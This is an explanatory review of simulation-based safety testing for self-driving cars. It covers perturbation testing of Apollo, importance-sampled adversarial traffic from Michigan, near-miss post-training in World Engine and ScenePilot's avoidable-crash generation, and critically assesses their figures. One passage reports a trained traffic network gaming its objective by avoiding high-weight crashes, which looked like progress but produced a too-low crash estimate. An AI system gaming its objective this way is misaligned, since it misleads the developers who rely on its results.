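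The tests of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, show most clearly how crashes can be the fault of the ego vehicle's own reaction to another car. In 144 tests, Foresee produced 25 collisions and 5 runs in which the vehicle got stuck. In most of the collisions, Apollo hit a fixed object such as a wall or a pole. When another car edged into its lane, the planner chose a sharp path around it. The steering then began to overcorrect from side to side, and the swings grew until the vehicle left the lane.

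### Are Foresee's changes small?

Foresee changes the steering by drawing a random value from the simulator's whole range, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). If every value is equally likely, the average turn is half the maximum, and only one draw in ten falls within 0.1 of straight ahead. The steering change therefore doesn't fit Naziri and Stocco's description of Foresee's changes as slight and realistic.

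For example, a car with 2.8 m between its axles and a maximum steering angle of 35° follows a circle with a radius of about 8.9 m when its front wheels are turned to half that angle. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), it moves 1.4 m sideways in the first second and about 5 m after two seconds, which is more than a lane's width. If the ego vehicle is alongside, it may have no way to avoid the collision. In a further experiment on four other maps, 181 of the 291 collisions were side collisions with other vehicles, which is consistent with neighbouring cars often swerving into the ego vehicle.

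Changing the vehicle model is harder to judge. Two similar cars may reach a crossing point a fraction of a second apart, which would be a fair test of a near miss, but replacing a cyclist with a pedestrian creates a different situation. Naziri and Stocco regard the changes as realistic because they stay within what CARLA allows, but CARLA also allows unrealistic behaviour, such as a car turning sharply into the one beside it for no reason.

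Cutting the clip may alter the drive as well. Foresee saves the position, direction and model of the other road users, but the paper doesn't list their speeds. Clips meant to last 10 s took 30 s on average, partly because vehicles waited at traffic lights or got stuck, so some collisions may have happened long after the risky moment. The paper gives no collision count for clips replayed without further changes, which would have shown how many crashes came from the cutting itself or from run-to-run variation.

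The researchers' own analysis adds to the doubt. They trained a classifier to predict which encounters would end in a crash once altered, using the lowest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. In one type of scenario, crashes followed encounters with a time to collision above 1,482 s (about 25 minutes) and a distance of more than 150 m. At least some of these encounters may never have been near misses, and the alteration or the cut may have created the danger. This seems more likely than Naziri and Stocco's conclusion that Foresee exposes subtle weaknesses that extreme values would not reveal.

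GenBo's binary search can check whether a successful drive was a near miss. Suppose a clip ends in a crash when the neighbouring car steers at 0.8 and ends safely when it keeps its original steering of 0. The tester can try 0.4, then 0.2 if that crashes or 0.6 if it doesn't, and keep halving the gap. After seven runs, the gap between a safe value and a crash is below 0.01. If the crash first appears at 0.02, the original drive was a near miss, but if it first appears at 0.7, the drive was safe and the other car had to swerve violently to cause a crash.

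### More crashes or more kinds of crash?

A search guided by closeness to collision can also keep finding the same type of crash. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises AV-Fuzzer for this. AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm to change the manoeuvres of the other vehicles. It keeps the scenarios in which they come closest to the ego vehicle and builds the next generation from them. After a few generations, most of the scenarios descend from a handful of similar near-collisions. Chen's group examined 100 consecutive steps of such a search and found that most of the collisions were of one type.

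The alternative has two stages and starts with conflicts, which are much more common than near-collisions. A conflict occurs when two vehicles reach the same place within 3 s of each other. The first stage looks for pairs of vehicles that reach the same place within 15 s and changes the other vehicle's speed to bring the arrivals closer together. For example, if the ego vehicle reaches a crossing point after 5 s and another car is 100 m from that point at 10 m/s, they arrive 5 s apart. Each mutation raises the other car's speed by 1 m/s, so after three mutations it travels at 13 m/s and arrives after 7.7 s. The gap is then 2.7 s, which counts as a conflict. This stage favours scenarios with many conflicts, regardless of how close each one is.

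The second stage alters the scenario with the most conflicts to try to turn them into collisions. It does use closeness, scoring each altered scenario by its average and shortest conflict times. Because a scenario can contain conflicts in several places, the search can move towards different collisions from the same starting point.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Apollo, on a straight road with two other cars. Over three runs of 1,600 search steps each, their two-stage method averaged 310 collisions and AV-Fuzzer 302, but their method found 11 types of collision and AV-Fuzzer found 5. MOSAT, which combines single changes into larger driving patterns, found 9 types and reached its first collision sooner. On a full city map, the two-stage method found 13 types and Legend, a tool that builds scenarios from accident reports, found 11.

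Both parts of the method contribute. Without the conflict stage, it found 7 types of collision. When the researchers also replaced the targeted speed changes with random ones, it found 4. The comparison with AV-Fuzzer is convincing, but the lead over MOSAT is less certain, because in one of its three runs the two-stage method found only 9 types. Chen's group sorted the collisions into types by eye, so another team might count them differently.

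The objection applies only partly to GenBo and Foresee, because both start afresh from many different moments rather than breeding successive generations from their closest calls. But GenBo can find only one kind of failure, and side collisions dominated Foresee's results on the four additional maps. The two-stage method finds more variety, but its crashes can lie far from any safe run. One of its changes slows another car by up to 6 m/s in one second, nearly as hard as the emergency braking in the 24 m example.

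## The University of Michigan's trained traffic and near-miss training data

The number of crashes that searches like GenBo and Foresee find does not show how often the vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic. Researchers at the University of Michigan built simulated traffic that causes crashes thousands of times more often than natural traffic but can still be used to estimate the natural crash rate. They have since worked on training driving policies on simulated near misses as well as crashes.

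### How far a vehicle must drive to reveal its crash rate

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the average US driver's crash rate at about 1.9 per million miles, or one crash every 530,000 miles. Suppose an autonomous vehicle crashes equally often, and a tester estimates its crash rate by driving it and counting crashes. After *N* crashes, the estimate has a relative margin of error of about 1.645/√*N* at 90% confidence. Getting within 30% therefore takes (1.645/0.3)², or about 30 crashes, which would require about 16 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need nearly nine months.

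An estimate that may be off by 30% cannot show that a vehicle is 20% safer than a human driver. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 270 crashes over about 142 million miles, or six and a half years of driving for the same fleet. Every major software update could change the crash rate, so the tester might have to start again each time.

Showing only that the vehicle is no worse than a human takes less driving. By the 3/*n* rule for repeated runs, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough for 95% confidence. But a vehicle exactly as safe as the average human would be expected to have three crashes in that distance, so it would pass only one time in 20.

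The same shortage affects learning. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) is named after the problem that safety-critical events are very rare among the enormous number of situations traffic can produce. In one highway simulation by Feng's group, the vehicle under test crashed about once in 6.3 million runs of 400 m each. A network that learns from the outcomes of such runs gets almost no information about crashes.

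### Making danger common and correcting for it

The Michigan method relies on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester makes dangerous behaviour more common than it naturally is, then gives each crash a weight that corrects for this. If the tester carries out *n* runs, the estimate is:

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × (sum of the weights *W* of all runs that ended in a crash)

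*W* = *P*/*q*

Here *P* is the probability that natural traffic would behave as the traffic did in that run, and *q* is the probability that the test traffic would.

Suppose a car in the next lane cuts in abruptly in one of every 10,000 encounters. The ego vehicle crashes in 20% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so the true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000 encounters. The tester makes the other car cut in during half of encounters. In 1,000 encounters there are then about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes, a raw crash rate of 10%. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weighted rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000, the same as the true rate. About 270 encounters are enough to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 1.5 million in natural traffic.

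In a longer run, *W* is the product of one factor for each moment when another vehicle chose what to do. If the test traffic changed the probabilities at a hundred of these moments, *W* could vary by many orders of magnitude from run to run, and a few crashes would dominate the estimate. The factor is 1 wherever the traffic behaves naturally, so Feng and colleagues change the probabilities at as few moments as possible.

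### Choosing the moments

The simulated cars brake, accelerate and change lanes with probabilities that match recordings of real driving. Every tenth of a second, the software calculates a criticality measure, which is a rough and deliberately high estimate of the chance that the ego vehicle will crash within about the next second. At critical moments, the software uses this measure to pick one nearby vehicle and one dangerous manoeuvre for it. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre between 0.1% and 99.9%. The vehicle's other options share the remaining probability in their natural proportions, and all other vehicles keep driving naturally.

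The network learns these probabilities by reinforcement learning, but rarity again makes training difficult. After each run, training adjusts the network's choices according to how the run ended. Most of those choices did not affect the outcome, so adjusting them only adds noise.

Feng and colleagues call their remedy dense deep reinforcement learning. They define a state as uncritical if every available action leads to the same expected result:

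*v*(*s*) = *q*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a*

In this formula, *v*(*s*) is the expected result from state *s*, and *q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected result after taking action *a* there. The method removes uncritical states from the training data and connects the critical ones as if they were consecutive. The researchers proved that this leaves the average adjustment to the network unchanged and never makes the adjustments noisier. If critical and uncritical moments are equally noisy, the variance falls in proportion to the share of moments kept. The researchers expect this condition to hold early in training, when the network's estimates are still mostly random.

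The Michigan researchers tested the remedy on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight cars nearest to the ego vehicle and earned a reward whenever the ego vehicle crashed. Removing uncritical states discarded 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes with this dense method but made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning. In one crash, a car cut in and forced the ego vehicle to brake, and 2.8 s later a car behind changed lanes, which led to the collision. The dense method drops the 28 uncritical steps in between, so the network can more easily connect the crash with the first cut-in.

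In practice, the researchers identify critical states only approximately. A measure that looks one second ahead could miss a manoeuvre whose danger takes longer to develop, such as pulling out to make the 3.5 s left turn. The proof applies only if the remaining states include all the critical ones.

Another problem was that the network could improve its score by keeping some crashes out of its training data. To keep the estimate stable, training penalises each crash according to its weight, and runs without a crash add no penalty. The network is meant to reduce the penalty by making likely crashes more frequent in the test, which lowers their weights. But if its own choices generate the training data, it can also reduce the penalty by never selecting a manoeuvre that leads to a crash with a large weight. When Feng's group trained it this way, crashes became more frequent during training,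 which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They fixed this by giving the dangerous manoeuvre a constant 1% probability in all training runs, whatever the network had learned.

### Simulated highways and two test tracks

The table compares the number of runs needed to get within 30% of the crash rate in natural traffic and in the trained traffic.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
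|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the researchers checked the estimate directly with 234 million runs in natural traffic, or about 37 crashes at the measured crash rate. In 3.15 million runs with trained traffic, the car crashed about 10,000 times, a rate some 20,000 times higher before weighting. After weighting, the two sets of runs agreed on the crash rate, the types of crash, the speed differences at impact and several measures of near misses. With about 37 natural crashes, though, this check is precise only to within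 about 27%, and less so for each type of crash.

The same figures show that uneven weights reduced precision. The 91,000 runs with trained traffic included about 290 crashes, but about 30 equally weighted crashes would have given the same precision. The method therefore still needed roughly ten times as many runs as it would have with equal weights.

On the tracks, a Lincoln sedan running Autoware drove on real roads among virtual cars. The highway track was at the American Center for Mobility and the urban one at Mcity, the university's test facility. A radio link sent the virtual cars' positions to the real car with an average delay of 33 ms. In the braking example, 29 ms of extra delay caused contact, so the link's delay could change the outcome of runs very close to the boundary, though it probably has little effect on the average crash rate.

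The reduction of more than 100,000 times on the tracks is less impressive than it looks. Feng's group used a simplified traffic model because they estimated that their detailed one would require about 10,000 laps, too many for a university team. The figures of 25 million and 21 million natural runs were also calculated, since no one could drive a real car around a track that often. The thousandfold reduction in simulation is much better supported because the researchers compared the method with direct counting.

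The real car received the virtual cars' positions by radio and did not have to detect them, so perception failures like the one in Tempe could not occur. The resulting crash rate therefore covers only Autoware's planning and control in this traffic.

In later Michigan tests, Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 simulated drives around Mcity without using any knowledge of how Autoware worked. These tests revealed Autoware's freeze in a small roundabout. In other drives, Autoware had the right of way and did not yield to a car that pushed in, and several of these encounters ended in crashes. A test that checks only whether the vehicle follows the rules might pass this behaviour.

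### One crash that outweighs twenty thousand

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the whole test. A single test's result can still be badly wrong if the vehicle has a weakness in situations that the test traffic does not make more common.

Suppose the ego vehicle in the cut-in example also has a software fault that causes a crash in one of every 50,000 encounters without a cut-in. This doubles the true crash rate to 4 in 100,000. In a test of 1,000 encounters, half have no cut-in, so the fault has only a 1% chance of causing a crash. In 99 tests out of 100, the tester gets an estimate of about 2 in 100,000, half the true rate. In the remaining test, the crash caused by the fault has a weight of about 2, as much as 10,000 of the other crashes, and the estimate is 50 times too high. The average over many such tests is correct, but a tester who sees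 no crash from the fault can't tell from the calculated interval that the estimate is too low, because the interval is based only on the crashes that occurred.

The Michigan highway test could have had the same problem. Its crashes had an average weight of about 0.00005, so all 10,000 weights added up to only about 0.5. A single crash in a run where every car behaved naturally would have had a weight of 1 and tripled the estimated crash rate. Because the estimate agreed with direct counting, the test is unlikely to have missed a large class of crashes for that vehicle, but a tester who uses the method to avoid direct counting can't make this comparison.

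The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the model of natural traffic. Feng and colleagues call the estimate unbiased because its expected value equals the crash rate in their simulated natural traffic, but that rate may differ from the rate on real roads. If drivers cut in abruptly twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes due to cut-ins will be half the true rate, and more runs will not correct the error.

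Testers can check a traffic model against real crash data in places where crashes are common. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, another Michigan paper, does this for one roundabout. Its simulated drivers crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, and the real rate was 1.21. The types and severity of crashes also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. But drivers at that roundabout crash about a hundred times as often per kilometre as the US average in Feng's paper, so the same check on an average road would need about a hundred times as much traffic. A model can also match the overall crash rate among human drivers and still misrepresent the manoeuvres that a particular autonomous vehicle handles badly.

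### The seesaw problem

Developers may find a failure without knowing how to fix it without causing others. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, calls this a "seesaw problem" in Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), an announcement of new research on training. He describes developers finding a problem and training the policy on simulated variations of it, only for another side of the same problem, or a completely new one, to appear later.

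A likely reason is that one network handles every situation, so adjusting it for one scene also changes what the vehicle does in similar scenes. In the left-turn example, suppose the policy turns and crashes when the oncoming car is travelling at 14.5 m/s. Training it only on that crash and similar ones teaches it to accelerate less. If the policy is smooth, it will then also accelerate too weakly when the oncoming car is travelling at 14 m/s.

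Near misses could help because they add examples in which the car narrowly avoids a crash. If a turn in front of a car travelling at 14 m/s is completed just in time, and the same turn ends in a crash at 14.5 m/s, the two examples together indicate that turning stops being the right action somewhere between those speeds. Biagiola and Tonella instead retrained their lane-keeping network on an autopilot's recoveries from the failing case in each pair.

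According to Liu, training works better with crashes and near misses together, and near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated tests. His near misses are safety-critical situations that the vehicle got through without crashing. Some of these may never have been close to the boundary between crashing and not crashing, so they would be of little use for locating it.

The Michigan-led study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, reports a 90% improvement in what the announcement calls the vehicle's "safety performance" in tests at Mcity. The announcement does not define this measure or say whether the baseline was the policy before the extra training or one trained on crashes alone. Only the second comparison would show what near misses add. The announcement's photo caption says "up to 90%", which suggests that the improvement varied. If the figure refers to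 the crash rate, the vehicle crashed a tenth as often as the baseline, but a drop from 200 crashes to 20 would be stronger evidence of this than a drop from 10 to one.

*Self-driving cars*, a shorter notice from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, describes the method as generating valuable training situations in simulation and prioritizing them. It repeats the 90% figure and credits earlier Michigan work with reducing test miles by 99.9%, the same thousandfold reduction from 2023. In July 2024 the same laboratory released *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"*, probably from an earlier stage of the project. The title suggests that the researchers applied dense learning to the autonomous vehicle itself as well as to the traffic around it.

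Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already tried training on near misses. In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, they trained the ego vehicle and its adversarial traffic at the same time. Rewarding the traffic for every collision would not discourage it from creating situations the ego vehicle cannot escape, so they rewarded it for coming close to a collision without causing one. They graded the reward on both sides of the collision boundary so that, after a collision, the traffic could still learn to make the next encounter slightly less severe. As the ego vehicle improved, the traffic adjusted to its ability. In their tests, the generated scenarios moved closer to near misses, and both the ego vehicle and the traffic became more capable. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly argues that crash prediction models must learn from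 crashes that did not happen.

A driving policy has nothing useful to learn from a crash that no action could have prevented, which is a reason to fine-tune it only on avoidable crashes. One of the crashes that Feng's group generated may have been unavoidable because three cars surrounded the ego vehicle.

### World Engine's altered recordings

*World Engine* (2026) describes a method that uses recordings of real traffic for post-training, which is further training of a policy that has already learned to drive by imitation. The researchers check where the policy's planned path would hit something in the recorded traffic or leave the road. They rebuild each of these scenes in 3D from the recorded images and laser scans, so that a simulator can show what the cameras would see if the car took a different path. A second model then generates new behaviour for the other road users. A recorded scene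 with one cut-in can become hundreds of variations, with some drivers giving way and others pushing in.

The policy drives through these scenes in closed loop and learns by reinforcement, mainly from moments when it fails or nearly fails. Two measures should limit the seesaw problem. The training data include ordinary recorded driving, and the reward includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy:

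total reward − λ × (difference between the new and original action probabilities)

Lowering λ lets the policy move further from its current behavior to avoid crashes, but the policy may also lose skills it had.

The researchers tested the method on nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving. They chose 288 rare test scenes in which baseline policies were likely to fail, and simulated 4 s of each. A run succeeded if the car neither collided nor left the road. The overall score in the table also accounts for progress and comfort.

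| Further training | Successful runs | Progress score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Common recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Rare recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Closed-loop driving in rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same with newly generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method reduced failures from about 76 to 32. This improvement is unlikely to be explained by the choice of test scenes, which were ones where baseline policies tend to fail. Such a choice could make almost any different policy look better, but further training on recordings did not raise the success rate.

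Some of the safety may come from driving more cautiously. Training on replays produced nearly as many successes as the full method but by far the least progress. A car that hardly moves usually succeeds in a 4 s test. Cao and colleagues' timid driver similarly avoided collisions by taking longer. Adding generated traffic to closed-loop training also raised the success rate but reduced progress, although the policy still made slightly more progress than the original policy.

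The table also shows a small trade-off. Further training on common recordings improved the policy's score on common scenes but made it fail more often in rare ones. The full method improved both. The researchers used only one round of post-training because the policy tended to become unstable when they tried several. They suspect that their network, with 58 million adjustable parameters, was too small to take in new corrections without disturbing what it had learned. Developers need repeated rounds to keep finding and fixing failures, so whether larger networks can handle them is an important open question.

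### From Huawei's simulator to 200 km in Shanghai

The researchers also applied World Engine to Huawei's driving system, which runs on more than a million vehicles. They trained a base policy on about 80,000 hours of recorded driving, then continued training it on a mix of one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. In Huawei's simulations, collisions fell by 45.5% in rare cut-in scenes, by 24.1% at intersections, and by 15.8% with pedestrians and cyclists. Across 10,986 common scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and those with fixed objects by 20.0%, so there was no sign that improving performance in rare scenes worsened it in common ones.

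The research group OpenDriveLab presents the 45.5% on its project website simply as a reduction in the collision rate, but the figure applies only to the 643 cut-in scenes and is the largest of the reductions. Its significance depends on the number of collisions, since a fall from 11 to 6 could easily be chance, while a fall from 110 to 60, the same percentage, is unlikely to be. Huawei's simulator also runs without waiting for the driving software, so results may vary between runs, and repeating each scene would make the comparison more reliable.

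On about 200 km of roads in Shanghai, the post-trained policy needed no intervention and the base policy needed one. The base policy failed to respond to a car merging into its lane and tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. This failure shows that the problem occurs outside simulation, but the test is very weak evidence that post-training fixed it. If both policies needed one intervention per 200 km on average, each would still have a 37% chance of completing the distance without any. By the 3/*n* rule, 200 km without an intervention is compatible with a rate as high as one every 67 km. The post-trained policy handled a similar merge smoothly, but the other car's position and speed would have been different.

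*World Engine* also reports limits in its training scenes. The method can find only types of failure that already occur in its recordings. The rebuilt images become less realistic as the car moves farther from its recorded path, a particular problem for practising emergency swerves. The traffic model is weaker for pedestrians and cyclists, which may help explain why, in rare scenes, collisions with them fell less than the other two kinds.

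### Training and testing on the same generator

A policy can also learn patterns specific to the simulator. Suppose every generated car slows down by the same amount before cutting in. A policy that learns to brake at this cue will do very well on new scenes from the same generator, but may respond too late to a real driver who cuts in without slowing.

Trained traffic makes this risk greater because developers can use it for both training and testing. When the 2023 method appeared, Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that such testing agents might create "a symbiotic relationship between testing and training". That would save a great deal of work, but the test would be least able to find weaknesses that the training had also missed. World Engine's nuPlan results have this problem to some extent, since the policy was trained and tested in the same simulator, although on different scenes.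 Huawei's quality-assurance tests are probably a more independent check.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a better test design. The researchers added 1,121 generated scenarios to an existing planner's training data and repeated the training three times with different random starting values. They then tested the planner on 616 new scenarios from their own generator and 640 from a different one. An improvement only on scenarios from their own generator would suggest that the planner had learned patterns specific to that generator.

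They also included 559 of the original recordings they had used to make the dangerous scenarios. These contain no attack to avoid, so the researchers measured how far the planner drove compared with the recorded driver and how often it braked harder than 3 m/s². A planner that had become safer only by braking for every approaching car would do badly on both measures.

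## ScenePilot: separating avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones

If nothing limits how adversarial traffic behaves, it can crash into any vehicle, however well that vehicle drives. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, start with the crash, placing a new car in contact with the ego vehicle at some point in a recorded scene. A trained model then works backwards to reconstruct how the car could have got there. The collision is certain as long as the ego vehicle drives as it did in the recording.

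Such a crash may reveal little about the ego vehicle. A car waiting at a red light cannot stop another from driving into it, and according to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), no vehicle in public traffic can guarantee safety through its own behaviour alone. Testers therefore need to identify avoidable collisions, which the ego vehicle could have prevented by some physically possible action. ScenePilot, a method from the University of Macau, is designed to generate only these.

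### Earlier tests of avoidability

Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a collision avoidable if the same driving system gets through the same scenario with different path planner settings. They compared a search that finds a collision first and then looks for settings that avoid it with one that looks for the collision and the settings together. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, because the first search can end with crashes too severe for any settings to prevent.

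If the search finds such settings, they prove the crash was avoidable without an expert having to judge it. If it finds none, the crash may still have been avoidable. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that the fault may lie in perception, control or the planner's own logic, which new settings cannot repair. A crash like the one in Tempe, where the software kept losing the pedestrian's track, could count as unavoidable even though early braking would have prevented it.

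Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, ask instead whether any driving policy at all could keep the ego vehicle safe from its present state *s*. They define

*V*(*s*) = minimum over all policies of (maximum over all later times of *h*)

where *h* is −1 while every other vehicle is more than 10 cm away and 18 when one is closer. If *V*(*s*) is zero or less, at least one policy avoids a collision. The set of all such states is the largest feasible region.

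Nobody can try every policy, so FREA trained a network to estimate the region from 300,000 recorded moments of simulated driving by two existing agents. It then trained adversarial traffic to get in the ego vehicle's way while the ego vehicle was inside the region, and to restore its safety when it left or was about to leave. At intersections in one CARLA town, the ego vehicle crashed in 5% of runs with this traffic and in 37.5% with similar traffic that ignored the region. Near misses were still more common with FREA's traffic than with ordinary traffic.

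The estimated region changed with the training settings, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to too little data. ScenePilot also objects that the region depends on a particular driving system. This is a fair criticism of the estimate but not of the definition, which covers every possible policy. If the two recorded agents rarely swerved, the training data contained little evidence of what swerving could achieve.

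### From safe distances to braking limits

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the limit from equations of motion, so it needs no recordings. It starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed at the company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a mathematical proof that following the rules prevents collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives such a proof for motion along a lane, using theorem-proving software. A car that follows the rules is meant not to cause a collision, but it can still be hit by drivers who break them.

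In RSS, the safe following distance allows for a reaction time, for the follower speeding up during that time, and for the follower then braking only moderately while the car ahead brakes hard. This caution makes sense on the road. In a generator of test scenarios, it would rule out many close situations that a car could still survive, so ScenePilot removes the reaction time and lets both cars brake at their limits. The distance a follower needs is then

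*d* = *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*ᵣ) − *v*𝒻²/(2*a*𝒻)

where *v*ᵣ and *a*ᵣ are the speed and maximum deceleration of the rear car, and *v*𝒻 and *a*𝒻 those of the front car. ScenePilot sets the maximum at 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 4 m/s² for other cars. An ego vehicle at 15 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s therefore needs 225/6 − 100/8 = 37.5 − 12.5 = 25 m. A reaction time of one second at constant speed would raise this to 40 m.

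ScenePilot calculates a sideways limit in a similar way and combines the two into a physical-feasibility score:

σ = 1 − √(*x*² + *y*²)

*x* is the missing share of the required distance along the road, and *y* is the missing share sideways. If the gap along the road is 20 m where 25 m is needed, *x* is 0.2. If the sideways gap is 15 cm where 30 cm is needed, *y* is 0.5. Together, these values give a score of 0.46. A negative score means the method classifies the collision as unavoidable.

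The score also accounts for steering. The method estimates the time *t* until contact from the current closing speed, and counts the sideways distance ½*at*² that the cars could gain by then. At 2 m/s², ScenePilot's limit on the ego vehicle's sideways acceleration, the vehicle could move 2.25 m sideways in 1.5 s, which is slightly more than a car's width. The formula counts this distance only if the cars are also closing on each other sideways, so it counts none when the ego vehicle is driving straight up behind another car.

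### Training traffic to cause avoidable crashes

Ruan and colleagues distinguish four regimes, according to what physics allows and what the ego vehicle can handle:

- ordinary traffic, far from both limits
- extreme manoeuvres close to the physical limit, which generators constrained only by physics tend to produce
- situations at the limit of one driving system's ability, where they place FREA's scenarios
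- the "boundary band", where the ego vehicle crashes although it could physically have avoided the collision

A left turn in front of a car approaching at 14.5 m/s belongs in the boundary band, because the ego vehicle could have waited safely. Half a second before impact, when the ego vehicle is already in the oncoming lane, it can no longer avoid the crash.

To find this band, ScenePilot also has to predict when the ego vehicle is likely to fail. A small network trained during simulation outputs this risk as a number between 0 and 1. It discounts a future collision by 5% for every tenth of a second, so a certain crash one second away counts as 0.60 and one three seconds away as 0.21. Because collisions are rare in the training runs, ScenePilot adds a signal at every step that rises as the nearest adversarial car gets closer. This speeds up learning without changing what the network should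 finally predict, because over a whole run the additions cancel out, apart from a known amount that depends on the starting state.

The adversarial traffic then learns to solve a constrained problem:

maximise total risk, subject to total feasibility ≥ ε

A higher ε keeps the traffic further from the physical limit. Training cycles through eight values of ε from 0 to 0.35. With ε below 0.1, 37.6% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 7.0% between 0.3 and 0.35, and no runs ended in a collision at 0.35 itself. Crashes are evidently much harder to provoke when the ego vehicle has plenty of room.

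A run can satisfy a constraint on the total score even if a crash becomes unavoidable. For example, if 95 of 100 time steps score 0.5 and the last five score −1, the average is still 0.43, even though the collision was unavoidable for the last half second. ScenePilot's shielding step therefore checks each moment separately. If the score is below ε now or at the next step, training uses that moment only to teach the traffic to restore feasibility. Otherwise, it uses the moment only to teach the traffic to raise the risk. FREA switches its training goal in much the same way. Despite its name, shielding does not block any action while the traffic is driving, so unavoidable situations can still occur.

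### Collision rates on SafeBench

The researchers tested ScenePilot on *SafeBench* (2022), a platform in which one component runs the driving system, another controls the traffic and the road, and a third scores the result. They used eight types of scenario in CARLA, including unprotected left turns and lane changes, with ten routes each. In each run, one of three driving policies controlled the ego vehicle. The policies, SAC, PPO and TD3, are named after the reinforcement learning algorithms used to train them.

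The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. For the generators SCSG and SCENGE, the paper gives only the average over the three policies.

| Scenario generator | SAC | PPO | TD3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 64.2% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 58.4% |
| AdvSim | 59.9% | 67.5% | 48.4% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 81.4% | 31.0% | 75.6% | 62.7% |
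| CARLA Scenario Generator | 72.5% | 57.9% | 72.6% | 67.6% |
| SCSG | – | – | – | 73.4% |
| SCENGE | – | – | – | 82.0% |
| ChatScene | 82.5% | 81.1% | 85.6% | 83.1% |
| ScenePilot | 94.6% | 88.5% | 85.0% | 89.3% |

The gain of 6.2 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between the averages of ScenePilot and ChatScene, the strongest competitor. ChatScene uses a language model to assemble scenario code from written descriptions. Most of the gain comes from SAC, the policy that ScenePilot trained against. On the other two policies, the average gain is 3.4 points, and ChatScene was slightly ahead on TD3.

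Like the crash counts of GenBo and Foresee, these rates measure how well the generator causes crashes, not how often a vehicle would crash on the road. For each route, the researchers trained the traffic for 3,000 runs, kept the ten most dangerous, and replayed those against all three policies. They lacked weights like the ones used in the Michigan tests to convert the results into a natural crash rate.

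The ego vehicles were also easy to force into a crash because each policy received only four numbers: the distance to its next waypoint, its speed, how fast it was turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. These inputs did not include the distance to that vehicle or any sign of a car coming from the side. A crash may have been physically avoidable, but no policy could reliably have avoided it with this information.

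Better-informed systems crashed much less. In a separate test with 100 unprotected left turns, TransFuser crashed in 16%, CARLA's built-in autopilot in 11% and PPO in 88%. In scenarios from KING, an older generator, the same systems crashed in 4%, 9% and 96%, respectively. ScenePilot's advantage over KING therefore also depends on which system is tested.

To compare how often crashes involved impossible situations, Ruan and colleagues chart the share of time steps before a crash with a negative feasibility score, leaving out the final 0.8 s. The share is much lower for ScenePilot than for ChatScene, but they do not state the values. The comparison also favours ScenePilot because it trained on the same score that they used to judge both methods. The share also does not show how many crashes were unavoidable from the start.

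### Training the ego vehicle on these crashes

A more practical test is whether the scenarios help a policy improve. The researchers fine-tuned the SAC policy separately for each scenario type, using crashes from eight of the ten routes. They then tested it on the other two routes, using about 40 scenes per type from several generators.

| Training of the SAC policy | Average | Left turn | Lane change | Straight road with obstacle | Turn with obstacle |
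|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.4% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ChatScene | 13.4% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on ScenePilot | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

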